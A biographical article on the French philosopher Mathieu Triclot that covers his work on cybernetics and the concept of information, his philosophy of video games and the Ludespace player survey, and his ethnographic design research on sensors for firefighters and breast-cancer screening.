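# Mathieu Triclot, French philosopher of technology: career and main publications

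## Training, the 2006 thesis and Le moment cybernétique (to 2008)

Mathieu Triclot is a French philosopher of technology who teaches at the Université de Technologie de Belfort-Montbéliard (UTBM), in eastern France. He works on the history of cybernetics and computing, the concept of information, and video games. His main books are *Le moment cybernétique* (2008) and *Philosophie des jeux vidéo* (2011).

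UTBM is a *université de technologie*, a type of French public university that trains engineers and also does research in technology, the humanities and the social sciences. Triclot is a *maître de conférences* there, a tenured teaching and research position below full professor. *Mathieu Triclot*, his author page in Issue, a journal of the Geneva art and design school HEAD, uses the usual English translation, "senior lecturer". It also places him in RECITS, UTBM's humanities and social science research group, now a team of the FEMTO-ST institute, and lists artificial intelligence among his subjects.

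### The doctorate and the move to Belfort

Triclot received a doctorate in philosophy and history of science in 2006, according to the author note to Triclot (2018), *Jeu, calcul, jeu vidéo*, a paper on games and calculation. His thesis was titled *La constitution de la notion d'information: le moment cybernétique*, roughly "How the notion of information took shape: the cybernetic moment". The Nantes university library catalogues it as Triclot and Parrochia (2006), *La constitution de la notion d'information*. Daniel Parrochia, a philosopher of science, was most likely the supervisor, since catalogues often list supervisors alongside doctoral students, but the entry doesn't give his role, the awarding university or the jury. No official record has been found of where Triclot studied before the doctorate, or of whether he passed the *agrégation*, the competitive national examination for teachers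 that many French academic philosophers take.

The year of his appointment at UTBM is also missing. He was there by December 2007, when he published an article that gives his address as the Récits laboratory in Belfort, but this affiliation does not show which post he held.

### Cybernetics and the quantity of information

The thesis, the article and the 2008 book all deal with the history of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things. Cybernetics took shape in the United States in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964). Wiener and his colleagues thought that an anti-aircraft gun tracking a plane and an animal reaching for food posed the same kind of problem. Each acts, receives signals about the result and uses them to correct its next action, a loop that engineers call feedback.

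Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a ship's pilot and introduced it in *Cybernetics* (1948). According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), which draws on Wiener's memoirs and an early French popularizer, the book came about partly by accident. In the spring of 1947 Wiener was in France for a mathematics congress, and the Paris publisher Enrique Freymann persuaded him to write the general survey he had always refused to write. He wrote it that summer in Mexico. The press of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wiener's own university, objected, and the two publishers agreed to publish it jointly. The book alternated between difficult mathematics and high-flown philosophical prose, but it was still reprinted five times in six months.

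In the same year Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". He and Wiener had reached equivalent definitions of a *quantity of information*, a number that measures how much uncertainty a message removes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The calculation multiplies the probability of each possible message by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign, giving an answer in bits. A fair coin yields 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time yields only about 0.47 bit, because anyone who knows the coin can usually guess the outcome.

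### What probability does in the formula

In *Information et entropie*, an article published in December 2007, Triclot argues that probability has two roles in the definition of information, a technical one for engineers and a philosophical one that begins when people ask what information really is.

In 1928 Ralph Hartley, also at Bell, proposed a measure of information, H = n log s, where n is the number of symbols in the message and s the number of symbols available to choose from. The formula includes no probabilities and treats every symbol as equally likely, so it does not account for the fact that some messages hardly ever occur.

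Triclot shows the consequence of this with an example. A source emits two symbols, one with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, so its H is 0.811 bit. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of a thousand symbols, but nearly all are so unlikely that an engineer can ignore them, leaving about 2⁸¹¹. Numbering these messages lets the engineer transmit a thousand symbols with about 811 binary digits, instead of the 1,000 needed on Hartley's measure. The 811 figure is a theoretical minimum. Shannon gave no general method for reaching it, and engineers deliberately keep some redundancy to protect against noise on the line.

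The gain has a price, and Triclot thinks most commentators have misidentified it. Ever since Warren Weaver's preface to the book edition of Shannon's articles, they have complained that the theory ignores meaning. For Triclot the real restriction goes deeper: H belongs to a source and never to a single message. An individual message has no quantity of information except the one it shares with everything else the same source might have sent. So the question of how much information a strand of DNA contains has no answer in Shannon's theory until somebody specifies a source and its probabilities. Triclot predicts endless disappointment for biologists who apply the formula anyway. (A later branch of mathematics, algorithmic information theory, does measure individual sequences, by the length of the shortest program that generates them.)

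Triclot's philosophical argument starts from an old ambiguity in probability. A probability of 1/2 can describe how often a coin lands heads in the long run (the frequency interpretation) or how strongly someone should expect heads (the epistemic interpretation). The calculations are the same either way. Triclot takes this distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking and applies it to H. Shannon's mathematics concerns only the statistics of random sources and contains no degrees of belief. Yet almost everyone explains the formula in terms of knowledge, saying that the less the receiver can predict, the more the receiver learns. Triclot concludes that the concept is "an unstable mix of belief-type and frequency-type elements".

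Engineers can tolerate this mixture, but the two readings diverge once someone applies the concept to physics, as the cyberneticians did through entropy. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy tends to increase in an isolated system. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had explained entropy statistically, as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with what an observer can measure of a system such as a gas. Shannon's formula has the same mathematical form, and on John von Neumann's advice Shannon called H "entropy" as well.

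A shared mathematical form proves little, since a formula that general turns up in many places. The cyberneticians used Maxwell's demon to make a physical link. James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a tiny being at a door between two chambers of gas, who lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. Heat would then pass from the cold side to the hot side without any work, violating the second law of thermodynamics. In 1929 Leo Szilard argued that acquiring the information the demon needs produces entropy. In his simplified version, with a single molecule in a cylinder, learning which half the molecule is in produces at least k log 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. One bit measures exactly this kind of choice between two equal possibilities.

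Wiener and the physicist Léon Brillouin both took up Maxwell's demon, and Triclot's central claim is that they used it in opposite ways. In a 1956 book, Brillouin argued that every measurement requires radiation and that radiation always increases entropy. He treated information and entropy as the same quantity with opposite signs. A perfectly exact measurement would produce an infinite amount of entropy, so in his view every term in physics expresses the limited knowledge of an observer with a particular apparatus, and all of physics becomes a matter of information.

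Wiener paid little attention to the entropy that measurement produces. His demon is a physical thing inside the gas, which sooner or later jostles it until it can no longer sort anything. Until then it works, and Wiener suggested that enzymes may be temporary demons of this kind, as perhaps are whole organisms, which hold off disorder for a while. On this view, information measures how organized something is and entropy how disorganized it is, and neither changes because somebody learns something. The probabilities do not reflect ignorance either, because Wiener took chance to be a basic feature of the universe.

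Triclot is more critical of Brillouin, whose proof he finds circular. Brillouin defines entropy as missing information about a system's true structure, then derives that information is the opposite of entropy. His definition already contains the philosophy he claims to derive from Maxwell's demon.

Triclot says only that the double meaning of probability explains part of the quarrel, and his caution is justified. He cites the physicist Jean Bricmont, who notes that someone can treat probabilities as degrees of belief and still hold that physics describes a world independent of us. Triclot also records in a footnote that Brillouin's first paper on the subject, in 1949, followed Wiener on the organization of living things, and that from 1950 on Brillouin dropped this question to study the entropy that measurement produces. That shift looks at least as much like a change of problem as a view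 about probability. The article explains convincingly why one formula allows two readings, but is less convincing about why each man chose his.

Rolf Landauer in 1961 and Charles Bennett in 1973 showed that some measurements can in principle be made without dissipating energy, and that the unavoidable dissipation occurs when the demon erases its memory. Triclot accepts this and calls the analogy between information and entropy largely obsolete. He still defends studying it, because the critics were aiming at Brillouin, while Wiener's version, with its objective view of probability, was not far from their own position. Shannon complained in 1956 about the fanfare around cybernetics, and historians have tended to follow him in separating the engineers' good mathematics from the philosophical claims attached to it. Triclot grants that these claims did not change the mathematics, which was essentially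 complete by 1948. But he argues that a historian of the cyberneticians' research programme should take them seriously because they influenced which questions the cyberneticians thought worth asking.

### Le moment cybernétique: signal, code and politics

Champ Vallon published *Le moment cybernétique: La constitution de la notion d'information* in 2008. The title reverses the two halves of the thesis title, and the book evidently grew out of that work. In November 2009, Triclot gave a seminar talk at Orsay, near Paris, which the French open archive HAL lists under the book's subtitle (Triclot, 2009).

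This work centres on a contrast between two conceptions of information, which Triclot calls *information-signal* and *information-code*. He defines them in the abstract of a later chapter, *Ontology and politics of information in the first cybernetics* (2024). Information-code is symbolic. On this conception, all that matters about a sentence is its sequence of letters, which is the same in ink, in Morse or in a computer's memory. Information-signal is physical and non-symbolic, such as a varying current or a form that matter has taken on. Triclot holds that the first cyberneticians favoured the signal conception.

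This goes against the common picture of cybernetics as the moment when the world was reduced to digits. The two definitions of 1948 help to explain how the same mathematics could support both conceptions. Shannon started from the discrete case, a string of symbols, and Wiener from the continuous case, the variation of a signal over time. The results are equivalent, though not identical (Wiener's measure can take negative values), so the formula cannot settle which conception is right. In the 2007 article, Triclot argues that Wiener never doubted that information was a physical quantity. On this reading, when Wiener made his well-known remark that information is neither matter nor energy, he was only denying that it was a quantity of energy, not siding with the conception of information as code.

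In the 2010 chapter Triclot also links the distinction to a difference between countries. He describes American cybernetics as essentially a physics of the signal, which French readers then turned into a science of control and action, close to management. His main evidence is an article in *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948, in which Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, announced the new calculators under the heading "towards the governing machine". Dubarle feared a world administered entirely by calculation. He saw very early that these machines would process information and not merely calculate. But he listed analogue and digital devices together, from reading machines for the blind to chess-playing machines, and largely missed the idea that now defines a computer, the universal machine that can run any program stored in its memory.

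Triclot links that fear to the technical facts. Louis Couffignal, who designed the first French calculating machines, said that his machine would replace an office of human calculators, and he modelled its internal organization on that of a firm. Dubarle's governing machine extended the same idea to the whole planet. Triclot argues that this idea, without the fear, became one of the main ways the French understood what a computer was for.

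He makes a similar argument about Wiener's politics in *Le moment cybernétique*, where he credits cybernetics with inventing the non-technical language people later used to think about the computer. The communication scholar Agathe Martin, who quotes this passage in *Norbert Wiener* (2014), reports that for Triclot, Wiener drew digital technology into a lasting conflict between a logic of property and control and a logic of freedom and free access. In another passage Martin quotes, Triclot writes that Wiener preferred a society where information moves horizontally, with plenty of feedback between its members, to a strict hierarchy with few and rigid channels.

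The preference follows from Wiener's theory that a society, like an organism, holds itself together by feedback. He thought small communities did this better than large ones, where mass communication has replaced exchanges between people. If a hierarchy narrows the channels of communication even more, it damages the feedback that keeps the society stable.

In *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, Triclot has since set out Wiener's position as a list of axioms, including that information is not immaterial, that it is not meant for trade and that governing machines are an illusion. In this list, Wiener also rejects "thinking gadgets" and the myth of robots replacing humans. The first axiom is the conception of information as signal, and its place among political principles shows how closely Triclot ties that conception to politics. Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology who edited the volume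 containing Triclot's 2024 chapter, summarises Triclot's analysis in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024): Wiener wanted to end the "inhuman use of human beings", and machines could take over the tasks that degrade people.

Responses to the 2008 book are easier to find in later scholarship than in journal reviews, and they are mostly favourable. Hui counts it among the key texts for understanding the successive waves of cybernetics, alongside N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman*. Moatti (2017) recommends it, with two other French histories, to readers who want to know how cybernetics developed, especially in France.

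Martin also praises Triclot's research as meticulous and pertinent, but she disputes his interpretation of Wiener's politics. She doubts that Wiener created the conflict over digital technology, and sees him as a pragmatist who described, quite pessimistically, choices that society would face anyway because of the new machines. Her evidence is that hackers, free-software developers and pirate parties almost never cite him. She says they act first and work out their ideals afterwards, and commentators then trace those ideals back to Wiener.

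The missing citations are a real problem for the claim that the free-software movement consciously drew on Wiener. They are less of a problem for the claim in the passage Martin quotes, which is about the terms in which people think of computers, because people can adopt a vocabulary without knowing where it came from. Triclot makes almost this point in the abstract of the 2024 chapter, where he speaks of "a cybernetics without cybernetics", whose concepts have spread everywhere while the name has dropped out of use. That would explain the lack of citations Martin found, but it does not show that the conflict began with Wiener. To show that, someone would have to trace how his arguments reached the programmers of later decades.

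## Video games in teaching, books, surveys and exhibitions, 2008 to 2019

Triclot came to video games, his second subject, through teaching. In 2008–2009, around the time *Le moment cybernétique* came out, he was teaching engineering students at UTBM a course on the cultural industries, which covered cinema and the relations between art, technology and commerce. He wanted the classes to upset the students' idea of philosophy and of research in the humanities. He had noticed some English-language academic writing on video games, so he brought in a pile of it at the start of the semester.

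In *Entretien avec Mathieu Triclot*, an interview by video link, Triclot told Gambardella and Lamarche-Toloza (2016) that much of the material bored him and didn't deal with what he was looking for. He and the students went through historical archives and replayed old games instead. He had played competitively as a doctoral student, and had since moved on to more varied games as independent developers began to make them.

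None of this work had to pass peer review, and Triclot thinks that shaped the result. In an ordinary department in 2009, he says, he would have disguised the topic, perhaps as research on interactive narrative, and done everything to avoid the words "video game". At Belfort he could study what playing is like. He still asked to publish his book under a pseudonym, because he didn't want to wreck a real research career over such an undignified subject. His publisher refused and told him he was being an idiot.

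The history of the field partly supports Triclot's view that the disguise was necessary. Triclot (2018), in *The Role of the Philosophy of Technology in French-Language Studies*, cites two communication researchers, Étienne Armand Amato and Étienne Perény, who found that their discipline had long used games mainly to illustrate theories of interactivity. But three people had completed doctoral theses on games in that discipline by 2008. Philosophers took up games later, around 2010, and Triclot suspects that their discipline's distance from popular culture held them back.

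### Philosophie des jeux vidéo

La Découverte published the book in 2011. Triclot had written a conventional opening chapter on his method and on why a philosopher should study games. He thought it would not interest readers outside universities, so he replaced it with a comic dialogue between Socrates and Mario, the hero of Nintendo's games. According to Snowdon's summary in *Un rêve tissé par le calcul* (2013), Socrates shows Mario that any single definition of video games would miss three quarters of them. The dialogue thus explains part of the method that the cut chapter had covered. Because no single definition is adequate, Triclot starts with the player instead.

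Triclot's central argument is that research needs to explain the experience of playing, which is more than a game's rules, code and images. He compares playing to reading a novel or watching a film in a cinema, because in each case people use an object to withdraw from everyday life and produce a state they could not otherwise reach. He calls this "instrumented experience". English-language *game studies*, which gained a journal of that name in 2001, had concentrated on rules and design. Triclot called for *play studies*, research on what players do and feel.

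To describe these states, he starts from Roger Caillois, who in 1958 sorted games into competition, chance, make-believe and vertigo. Caillois thought some combinations of these improbable, but Triclot finds two of them flourishing in video games. Arcade players seek vertigo through acceleration, and players of more recent games explore a simulated world almost without limit. He also compares games with cinema. Film-makers seldom show a long sequence through a character's eyes or hold a shot for long, because viewers get disoriented and can do nothing about it. Both are normal in games, because a disoriented player can act.

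The middle of the book covers the history of games in the university laboratory, the arcade and the living room. Each place encouraged what Triclot calls a "system of experience" (*régime d'expérience*), a lasting combination of player, machine, place and commerce. He adapted the idea from the film theorist Christian Metz, who had studied the spectator's relation to the cinema as well as the meaning of films.

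*Spacewar* is his example for the laboratory. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in the early 1960s for a computer called the PDP-1. Two players steer spaceships near a star and fire torpedoes at each other. The ships obey Newton's laws, so a ship keeps drifting after its engine stops, and the difficulty is managing acceleration. Triclot sees this as an experience of total control over a simulated universe, which he links to the game's origins. In *Entretien avec Mathieu Triclot* (Triclot and Barnabé, 2018), he explains that the PDP-1's display descended directly from the screens of SAGE, the American air-defence system, which military operators had used to track enemy aircraft.

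In the arcades of the 1970s, the computer became a fairground attraction and offered the opposite experience. Players now paid for speed, near-accidents and the loss of control, which Triclot calls "mechanical vertigo". For the living room, he reads the hero, villain and captive princess of *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) as a child's Oedipal drama, played out under a mother's protective eye. This is the least convincing of the three cases, because stories about rescuing princesses are far older than consoles.

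The case for *Spacewar* is stronger because the link to air defence is a piece of hardware, but there are rival explanations. The programmers said they chose the theme because they loved space opera, and two ships against a dark background were easy to draw. The torpedoes ignored the star's gravity to save computing time, which the programmers excused by calling them "photon torpedoes". Triclot accepts all this and says that such causes are often impossible to separate. He also warned Barnabé against generalising from *Spacewar*, since sports titles seem to dominate the lists of university games he had collected. His warning was about science fiction, but it also applies to his own claim about control.

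Triclot is most interested in the trance that arcade games produce. In the 2016 interview he cites the writer Georges Duhamel, who attacked cinema around 1930 for leaving its viewers motionless and unable to concentrate. Triclot finds the attack crude and very similar to today's complaints about phones. But he thinks hostile critics often describe a medium better than its defenders, who want games to look like wholesome family fun. Things move very fast on the screen while the player's body hardly moves, and this difference produces a small trance. He thinks "addiction" is the wrong word for this, but he accepts that the effect is real. In his 2018 paper on games and calculation, Triclot describes the computer as a "dispenser of trance and fiction".

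The last part of the book is about politics. Triclot looks first at what games depict, then at what their rules require, and finally at the position they put the player in. *The Sims* celebrates sharing and equality, but its players have to keep accumulating money and possessions. He argues that because economic and political power now works through computers, games are an especially good place to learn how that power affects people. They train players to treat themselves as sets of parameters to optimise, which he calls "a pocket totalitarianism". The epilogue retells the end of *Metal Gear Solid 2*, in which the hero discovers that his whole mission was a simulation designed to collect data.

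### How readers took the book

Snowdon admired the book as an introduction for people who had never used a console and as a stimulating essay for those who had. But he wanted more on the different kinds of time in games, and more theory behind the distinction between play and work, on which the eighth chapter depends. He also wondered whether a political outlook taken mainly from Theodor Adorno, the German critic of mass culture, was broad enough for the possibilities the book raises. Triclot never really developed the book's political side. By 2016 he said he had completely dropped the political aesthetics of games and was returning to some of its questions through research on connected sensors.

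Librarians and the general press took up the book more eagerly than the specialist games press, although the website jeuxvideo.com interviewed Triclot. People in the industry contacted him much later. He attributes the book's success to timing, because librarians who wanted to bring games into their institutions could point to a work of philosophy, though he had never aimed to make games respectable. A new edition followed in 2017, but it is unclear whether he revised the text. Lacroix (2019) reviewed it in *Communication*, a journal at Université Laval in Quebec, under the title *Mathieu TRICLOT (2017), Philosophie des jeux vidéo*.

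Some philosophers were less welcoming, and colleagues told Triclot that his philosophy was "a bit light". He wasn't surprised and didn't entirely disagree. He told Gambardella and Lamarche-Toloza that when he's in a hurry, he says he does anthropology of technology. He defends the word "philosophy" because he invents concepts, and does so close to fieldwork and small experiments instead of starting from grand categories. This fairly describes his work after 2011, but it fits the book itself less well, since he later classified its material as historical.

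The sociologist Laurent Trémel also objected, complaining that researchers were abandoning the critical sociology of games to describe how people play. Triclot largely conceded the point. He said Trémel wanted studies of ideology and of how companies produce games, while Triclot's group had chosen ethnography and a sociology of culture in the tradition of Pierre Bourdieu. But he still saw a need for criticism. He said big studios present as neutral what is often sexist or imperialist, and he wanted critics to address particular games and production methods instead of "the video game" in general.

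### Ludespace: counting the players

Soon after the call for play studies, France's national research agency gave the Ludespace project 179,649 euros for 36 months from September 2011, according to the ANR's *VIdeo game spaces in France* (2011). Hovig Ter Minassian, a geographer at the University of Tours, coordinated the project. The team's book on the results, *La fin du Game ?* (Berry, Boutet and colleagues, 2021), lists nine authors: Triclot, the only philosopher, and eight others from sociology, geography, education and linguistics.

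The polling organisation CREDOC telephoned 2,042 adults and 500 people aged 11 to 17 between 18 June and 11 July 2012, according to *Questionnaire LUDESPACE* (2012), published by CITERES, the project's laboratory at Tours. The interviewers mostly avoided the term "video game" and asked about 19 kinds of game one at a time, starting with preinstalled games such as Solitaire and Minesweeper. People who play cards on an office computer often don't think of this as playing a video game, so a direct question would have missed them.

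*Jouer aux jeux vidéo en France* (Rufat, Ter Minassian and Coavoux, 2014) reports that nearly two thirds of the survey sample had played video games in the previous 12 months. In a 2008 culture ministry survey, which had asked people directly about video games, the figure was about 40%. The three researchers think much of the gap may come from the difference in questions, and only part of it from four years of growth. Teenagers made up a fifth of the sample, and more than 97% of them played, which raised the overall figure. For adults alone, *Qui sont les joueurs de jeu vidéo en France ?* (Rufat, Coavoux and colleagues, 2013) puts the share at almost six in ten. Just over one adult in ten played daily or nearly so, and Solitaire was the most popular game in the country.

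The team also grouped players by where they played:

| Group | Share of players | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 36% | Almost only at home, often games already installed on the device |
| Sedentary | 21% | Mostly at home, sometimes with relatives |
| Nomads | 12% | On transport, in public places and elsewhere |
| Neighbourhood players | 11% | At neighbours' homes |
| Mobile workers | 9% | At work and while travelling |
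| Ubiquitous | 9% | Nearly everywhere, including internet cafés |

Teenage boys were over-represented in the ubiquitous group, the one closest to the usual picture of a gamer. The invisible group, four times as large, included many retired people and many women over 35 living with a partner and children. How much people played depended most on age and did not vary with region or town size.

Triclot concluded that researchers in his field were studying their own habits. Berry and colleagues report that massively multiplayer online games account for between 22% and 55% of articles in the main specialist journals, while in the ministry's 2008 data only 0.16% of the population played them. If scholars could study just one video game, Triclot said, it should be Solitaire. When members of the team presented this comparison at a seminar in Tampere, Finland, it was poorly received. One critic said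 that by the same logic literary scholars should give up Flaubert and Balzac for cereal boxes. Triclot replied that he would very much like to study how people read cereal boxes. The critic had a point, since popularity doesn't decide what is worth studying closely, but it does matter when scholars draw general conclusions about players from a few unusual games.

Alongside the survey, the researchers interviewed 26 people at home and filmed nine play sessions of one to five hours. Triclot worked on ways of marking up the recordings to follow changes in a player's involvement, and on the rhythm of button presses. The films show people teasing each other, watching someone else play, getting lost and getting bored. Many enjoyed games they were bad at. Nine sessions, mostly with middle- and upper-class players, cannot represent a country, but they complicate the 2011 book's account of each place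 as having one dominant experience, because a single evening of play at home included several.

### La fabrique des jeux vidéo and the exhibition

In October 2013 La Martinière published *La fabrique des jeux vidéo*, which Triclot edited with the game developer Olivier Lejade. It is a 200-page illustrated book on how people make games. According to the Video Game Library's catalogue entry, it includes preparatory drawings, diagrams of scenes and contributions by scientists on players, the brain and addiction. The Ludespace team published early results in the book.

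The two editors also curated *Jeu vidéo, l'expo*, which opened that autumn at the Cité des Sciences, the Paris science museum. Triclot wanted to avoid the two usual formats. He thought that displays of old machines relied on nostalgia and attracted only people who already played, and that art exhibitions presented games on white walls for visitors to admire. He and Lejade wanted visitors to play, on devices designed for a museum, and to notice how different the experiences were.

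That plan led to conflict with the museum. As Triclot describes it, an outside curator there normally writes or checks the texts and leaves the exhibits to the staff. He and Lejade thought that designing the exhibits was most of the job, so they intervened in work that the staff considered their own. People inside the museum also disagreed with one another about the exhibition's purpose. The curators had to fight repeatedly to get their way, and they first saw some of the exhibits on opening day, despite asking regularly to see them. This account comes from Triclot alone, more than two years after the event.

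He still thought the exhibition original and partly successful, and said it had drawn the visitors it needed. But he thought it failed to show what players do for themselves, such as festivals and collaborative creation. The museum did have an exhibit titled *Communautés Créatives* ("Creative Communities"), but according to Coville (2015), in *Mise en scène des corps et interfaces gestuelles dans une exposition*, it was a place to consult information about games by gesture, through a Kinect sensor. Visitors also did not necessarily see what the curators had intended. After ten months of research with the public, Coville (2014), in *Les publics d'une exposition sur le jeu vidéo (3/3)*, was struck by how visitors perceived a historical thread in the exhibition.

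Triclot preferred a smaller show he had worked on near Montbéliard at about the same time. Its title said that video games are a sport and not an art, and its exhibits made visitors use their bodies. He wanted to know why curators always choose *Journey*, an admired art game, and never the football series *FIFA*.

### Philosophy among the other disciplines

In his papers of 2018 and 2019, Triclot asks what philosophers can add once sociologists and others have begun to observe players. He argues in the 2018 chapter that French-language researchers differ from their English-language colleagues in putting play before game design and, for the most part, in staying within existing disciplines instead of founding a new one. He connects the emphasis on play with older French writers on the subject, especially the philosopher Jacques Henriot, who founded a department of play sciences at the University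 of Paris 13 and remains almost unknown abroad.

He then compares four works, including his own. Perény starts from the technology of interactive images, and Raphaël Koster from 149 interviews with players. Elsa Boyer uses phenomenology, the philosophical description of consciousness, to examine the conflict between perceiving a game world and perceiving the room around it. Triclot's book covers around a hundred games, compared with fewer than five each for Perény and Boyer, but he lists semiology (the study of signs) and game design as its blind spots. The lack of design analysis is a serious gap, because he can say that arcade games produce vertigo but has less to say about why one racing game does it better than another.

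In *La philosophie au risque du jeu*, Triclot (2019) introduces seven articles that grew out of a 2017 workshop at the Sorbonne. He tests them against a view he takes from the sociologist Cyril Lemieux, that philosophers may open up a subject but empirical researchers should then take it over. Several contributors keep a role for philosophy by asking what makes an experience possible at all. Thomas Morisset, for instance, asks how a judgement about skilled technique can count as aesthetic when it lacks the disinterestedness Kant required, rather than collecting players' opinions of beautiful moves. Triclot presents this approach sympathetically, but it isn't his own. In the 2018 chapter he had warned that philosophers who reserve such questions for themselves find it hard to get back to the facts.

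He also remarked that nobody had to justify philosophical work on games any more, a change from the time when he had wanted a pseudonym. All the contributors were men, which he called "disastrous", and he said that women had faced obstacles throughout the preparation of the issue.

Research on games had become respectable but had not brought many jobs. In 2016 Triclot said that the field had hit a ceiling in France. Apart from groups at Paris 13 and in Lorraine, he saw no centre where people could pursue it steadily, and laboratories elsewhere kept drawing researchers like him and Ter Minassian towards other topics. He blamed the shortage of money in French universities, lingering distrust of the subject, and the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), a qualification above the doctorate that French academics need before they can direct theses on their own. Most of the people who had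 built the field were *maîtres de conférences* without the HDR. They could not train doctoral students to carry their results forward, so newcomers often started again without knowing the earlier work. Belgian researchers had no such barrier, he said, and were setting up a dedicated laboratory in Liège.

His interviewers raised communication researcher Fanny Lignon's argument that separate film departments had cut film research off from other disciplines, and that game research should avoid the same isolation. Triclot agreed that film scholars had become rather inward-looking. But he pointed out that studying games is already normal in Lignon's discipline, so she needs a separate department for it less than a geographer or a philosopher does.

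The research itself may not have stalled. Berry and colleagues note that the number of French-language theses connected with games grew during the 2010s, and young researchers were over-represented in the 2019 issue. But supervision was still a problem, and it affected Triclot directly. He sat on the jury when Brice Roy, a contributor to that issue, defended a doctorate on digital play on 3 April 2019. The list of jury members in Roy's *Penser le jeu à l'ère du numérique* (2019) includes the letters HDR (the French qualification to supervise doctorates) after another *maître de conférences*'s title, but not after Triclot's.

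## Technological design and later work on cybernetics, 2016 to 2026

### Sensors for firefighters

By 2016 Triclot was moving from games towards connected sensors, and he later published on two projects in which social scientists worked with engineers. The first, RESponSE, aimed to protect firefighters from heart attacks, one of their main causes of death. The engineers wanted to fit jackets with sensors that would track each wearer's location, skin temperature, breathing and heart activity. Real-time readings would let the fire service pull someone out of a fire and get them medical help sooner.

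Triclot wrote about the project with Bénédicte Rey and Nicolas Simoncini in a 2021 collection from UTBM's press. In the title of their chapter, they call for a design approach based on ethnography, the close observation of people in their own surroundings. Rey and Simoncini describe the fieldwork in a later chapter (in *Aller à la rencontre des milieux par l'enquête*), but they write as "we" and don't specify what Triclot did.

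The team presented the jackets at the fire station in Besançon, and the meeting seemed to go well. Then someone phoned the team's doctoral student, himself a firefighter, to say that a nurse called Jacques Vabre was interested and wanted to see them. The team went round the station asking for his office, and everyone laughed, until the commander admitted that no such nurse existed. Jacques Vabre is a French brand of coffee. The joke was about the coffee machine, where the firefighters say the doctors and other shirkers stay while everyone else is out on calls.

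The firefighters rejected the sensors outright, although nobody had objected during the meeting, when the researchers kept asking for comments. Firefighters can only go out on calls if the medical service certifies them as fit, and they feared that doctors would use the data to withdraw the certificate. Going out on calls is often the reason they joined, so losing that right is a humiliation. Some already avoided the station doctor when they were injured. Rey and Simoncini concluded that by designing the sensors they had, without realizing it, been reshaping a conflict between firefighters and doctors.

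The researchers then spent some time at the station as trainees. People began to talk about the jackets only after this, and it helped that the researchers could keep up on the morning runs. The second problem they found was that firefighters have very little time to dress when the alarm sounds. Some put their gear on in the vehicle, so an extra jacket would probably have gone unused.

The team proposed changing a device that firefighters already used, a shoulder beacon that sounds a loud alarm if its wearer stops moving for too long. They redesigned it as a watch because many firefighters already wore one, and because a watch would also cover the hours between fires, when heart attacks are at least as much of a danger. They dropped nearly all the planned medical sensors and kept only a pulse reading not linked to any named person, with an alarm at 45 beats a minute, a standard threshold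 for an abnormally slow heartbeat.

Rey and Simoncini acknowledge that this was a hard choice. The full set of sensors might have saved lives, but it could also have ranked firefighters by health and discouraged the volunteers, who are usually less fit than the professionals, when the service was already short of resources. The watch's slow-pulse alarm also gives far less warning of heart trouble than an electrocardiogram, and false alarms seem likely during rest periods because very fit people can have a resting pulse close to 45. Rey and Simoncini explain convincingly why the jacket would have failed, but although they consider the watch's threshold medically sound, they report no trial to show that the watch would work.

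### A bra for breast cancer screening

Triclot also co-wrote, with nine others, a 2021 article in the journal *Santé publique* on SBra, a bra with sensors meant to detect breast cancer from electrical impedance and skin temperature. The doctors and engineers had already agreed that people would use it as a portable alternative to mammography, either with a health professional or at home. They presented it both as a revolution and as something that would change nothing in ordinary medical practice.

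But a medical secretary in a gynaecologist's waiting room told the researchers that she expected to spend her days on the telephone, explaining blinking lights to patients and calming those who were frightened. If doctors used the bra in their practices instead, nurses, care assistants and secretaries would have to clean, charge and fit it.

The researchers therefore looked for places where staff could take on this work without worsening their working conditions, such as multidisciplinary health centres and a hospital radiotherapy department. There they learned of patients nobody had planned for, including disabled women who could not have an ordinary mammogram and women who refused organised screening. The team replaced the single bra with several, which had different levels of medical precision, and no longer aimed to match mammography everywhere. Interviews cannot establish whether a less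 precise test would help these women, because that is a clinical question.

### Milieu-oriented design

Both projects are examples of what Triclot and his colleagues call milieu-oriented design (*conception orientée milieux*). The method starts from the setting in which people will use a technology and from those who live or work there. The idea of a milieu comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. An environment is what surrounds a living thing, whereas a milieu is the world as it matters to that creature. Rey and Simoncini illustrate the difference with the philosopher Baptiste Morizot's work on wolves. Someone who studies how wolves perceive their territory may protect sheep with a barrier of scents instead of a fence, because scents mean something to a wolf.

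The method has two minimum requirements. Designers have to know the milieu, and they have to anticipate how the technology will change the people and practices in it. Rey and Simoncini say that this starts when designers leave their own workplace. They rank the usual research methods by a single test, the chance that each would have led them to Jacques Vabre:

- An online questionnaire has almost no chance, because people can only answer in the designers' terms, and nobody controls who replies.
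- Personas, which are invented portraits of typical users, make designers consider other points of view but leave them thinking in the users' place.
- Focus groups bring in real people, but on the designers' ground, where participants tend to be polite.
- User-centred methods send designers into the field, but usually for hours or days, and mostly to watch how people handle the object itself.

The test favours long fieldwork because the researchers built it from a case in which fieldwork had succeeded. They accept that questionnaires are useful later, when an established group of users can compare versions of a prototype. They also admit that they were lucky to learn of the firefighters' objection so early. Their one case therefore doesn't show how much a company could learn from a few weeks of user research.

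Rey and Simoncini offer designers in the field three maxims: expect more people than planned, ask who will look after the device, and ask where power lies. They illustrate the first with Myrte, a Corsican plant built to store solar energy as hydrogen. The hill chosen for it, near Ajaccio, looked deserted. During the work, an impact study found protected tortoises, an astronomy club insisted on keeping its observation point, and people worried that boar hunters might shoot the gas tanks. The authorities considered stopping construction, but the builders eventually cut openings in the fences for the tortoises, made a place for the astronomers and buried the tanks.

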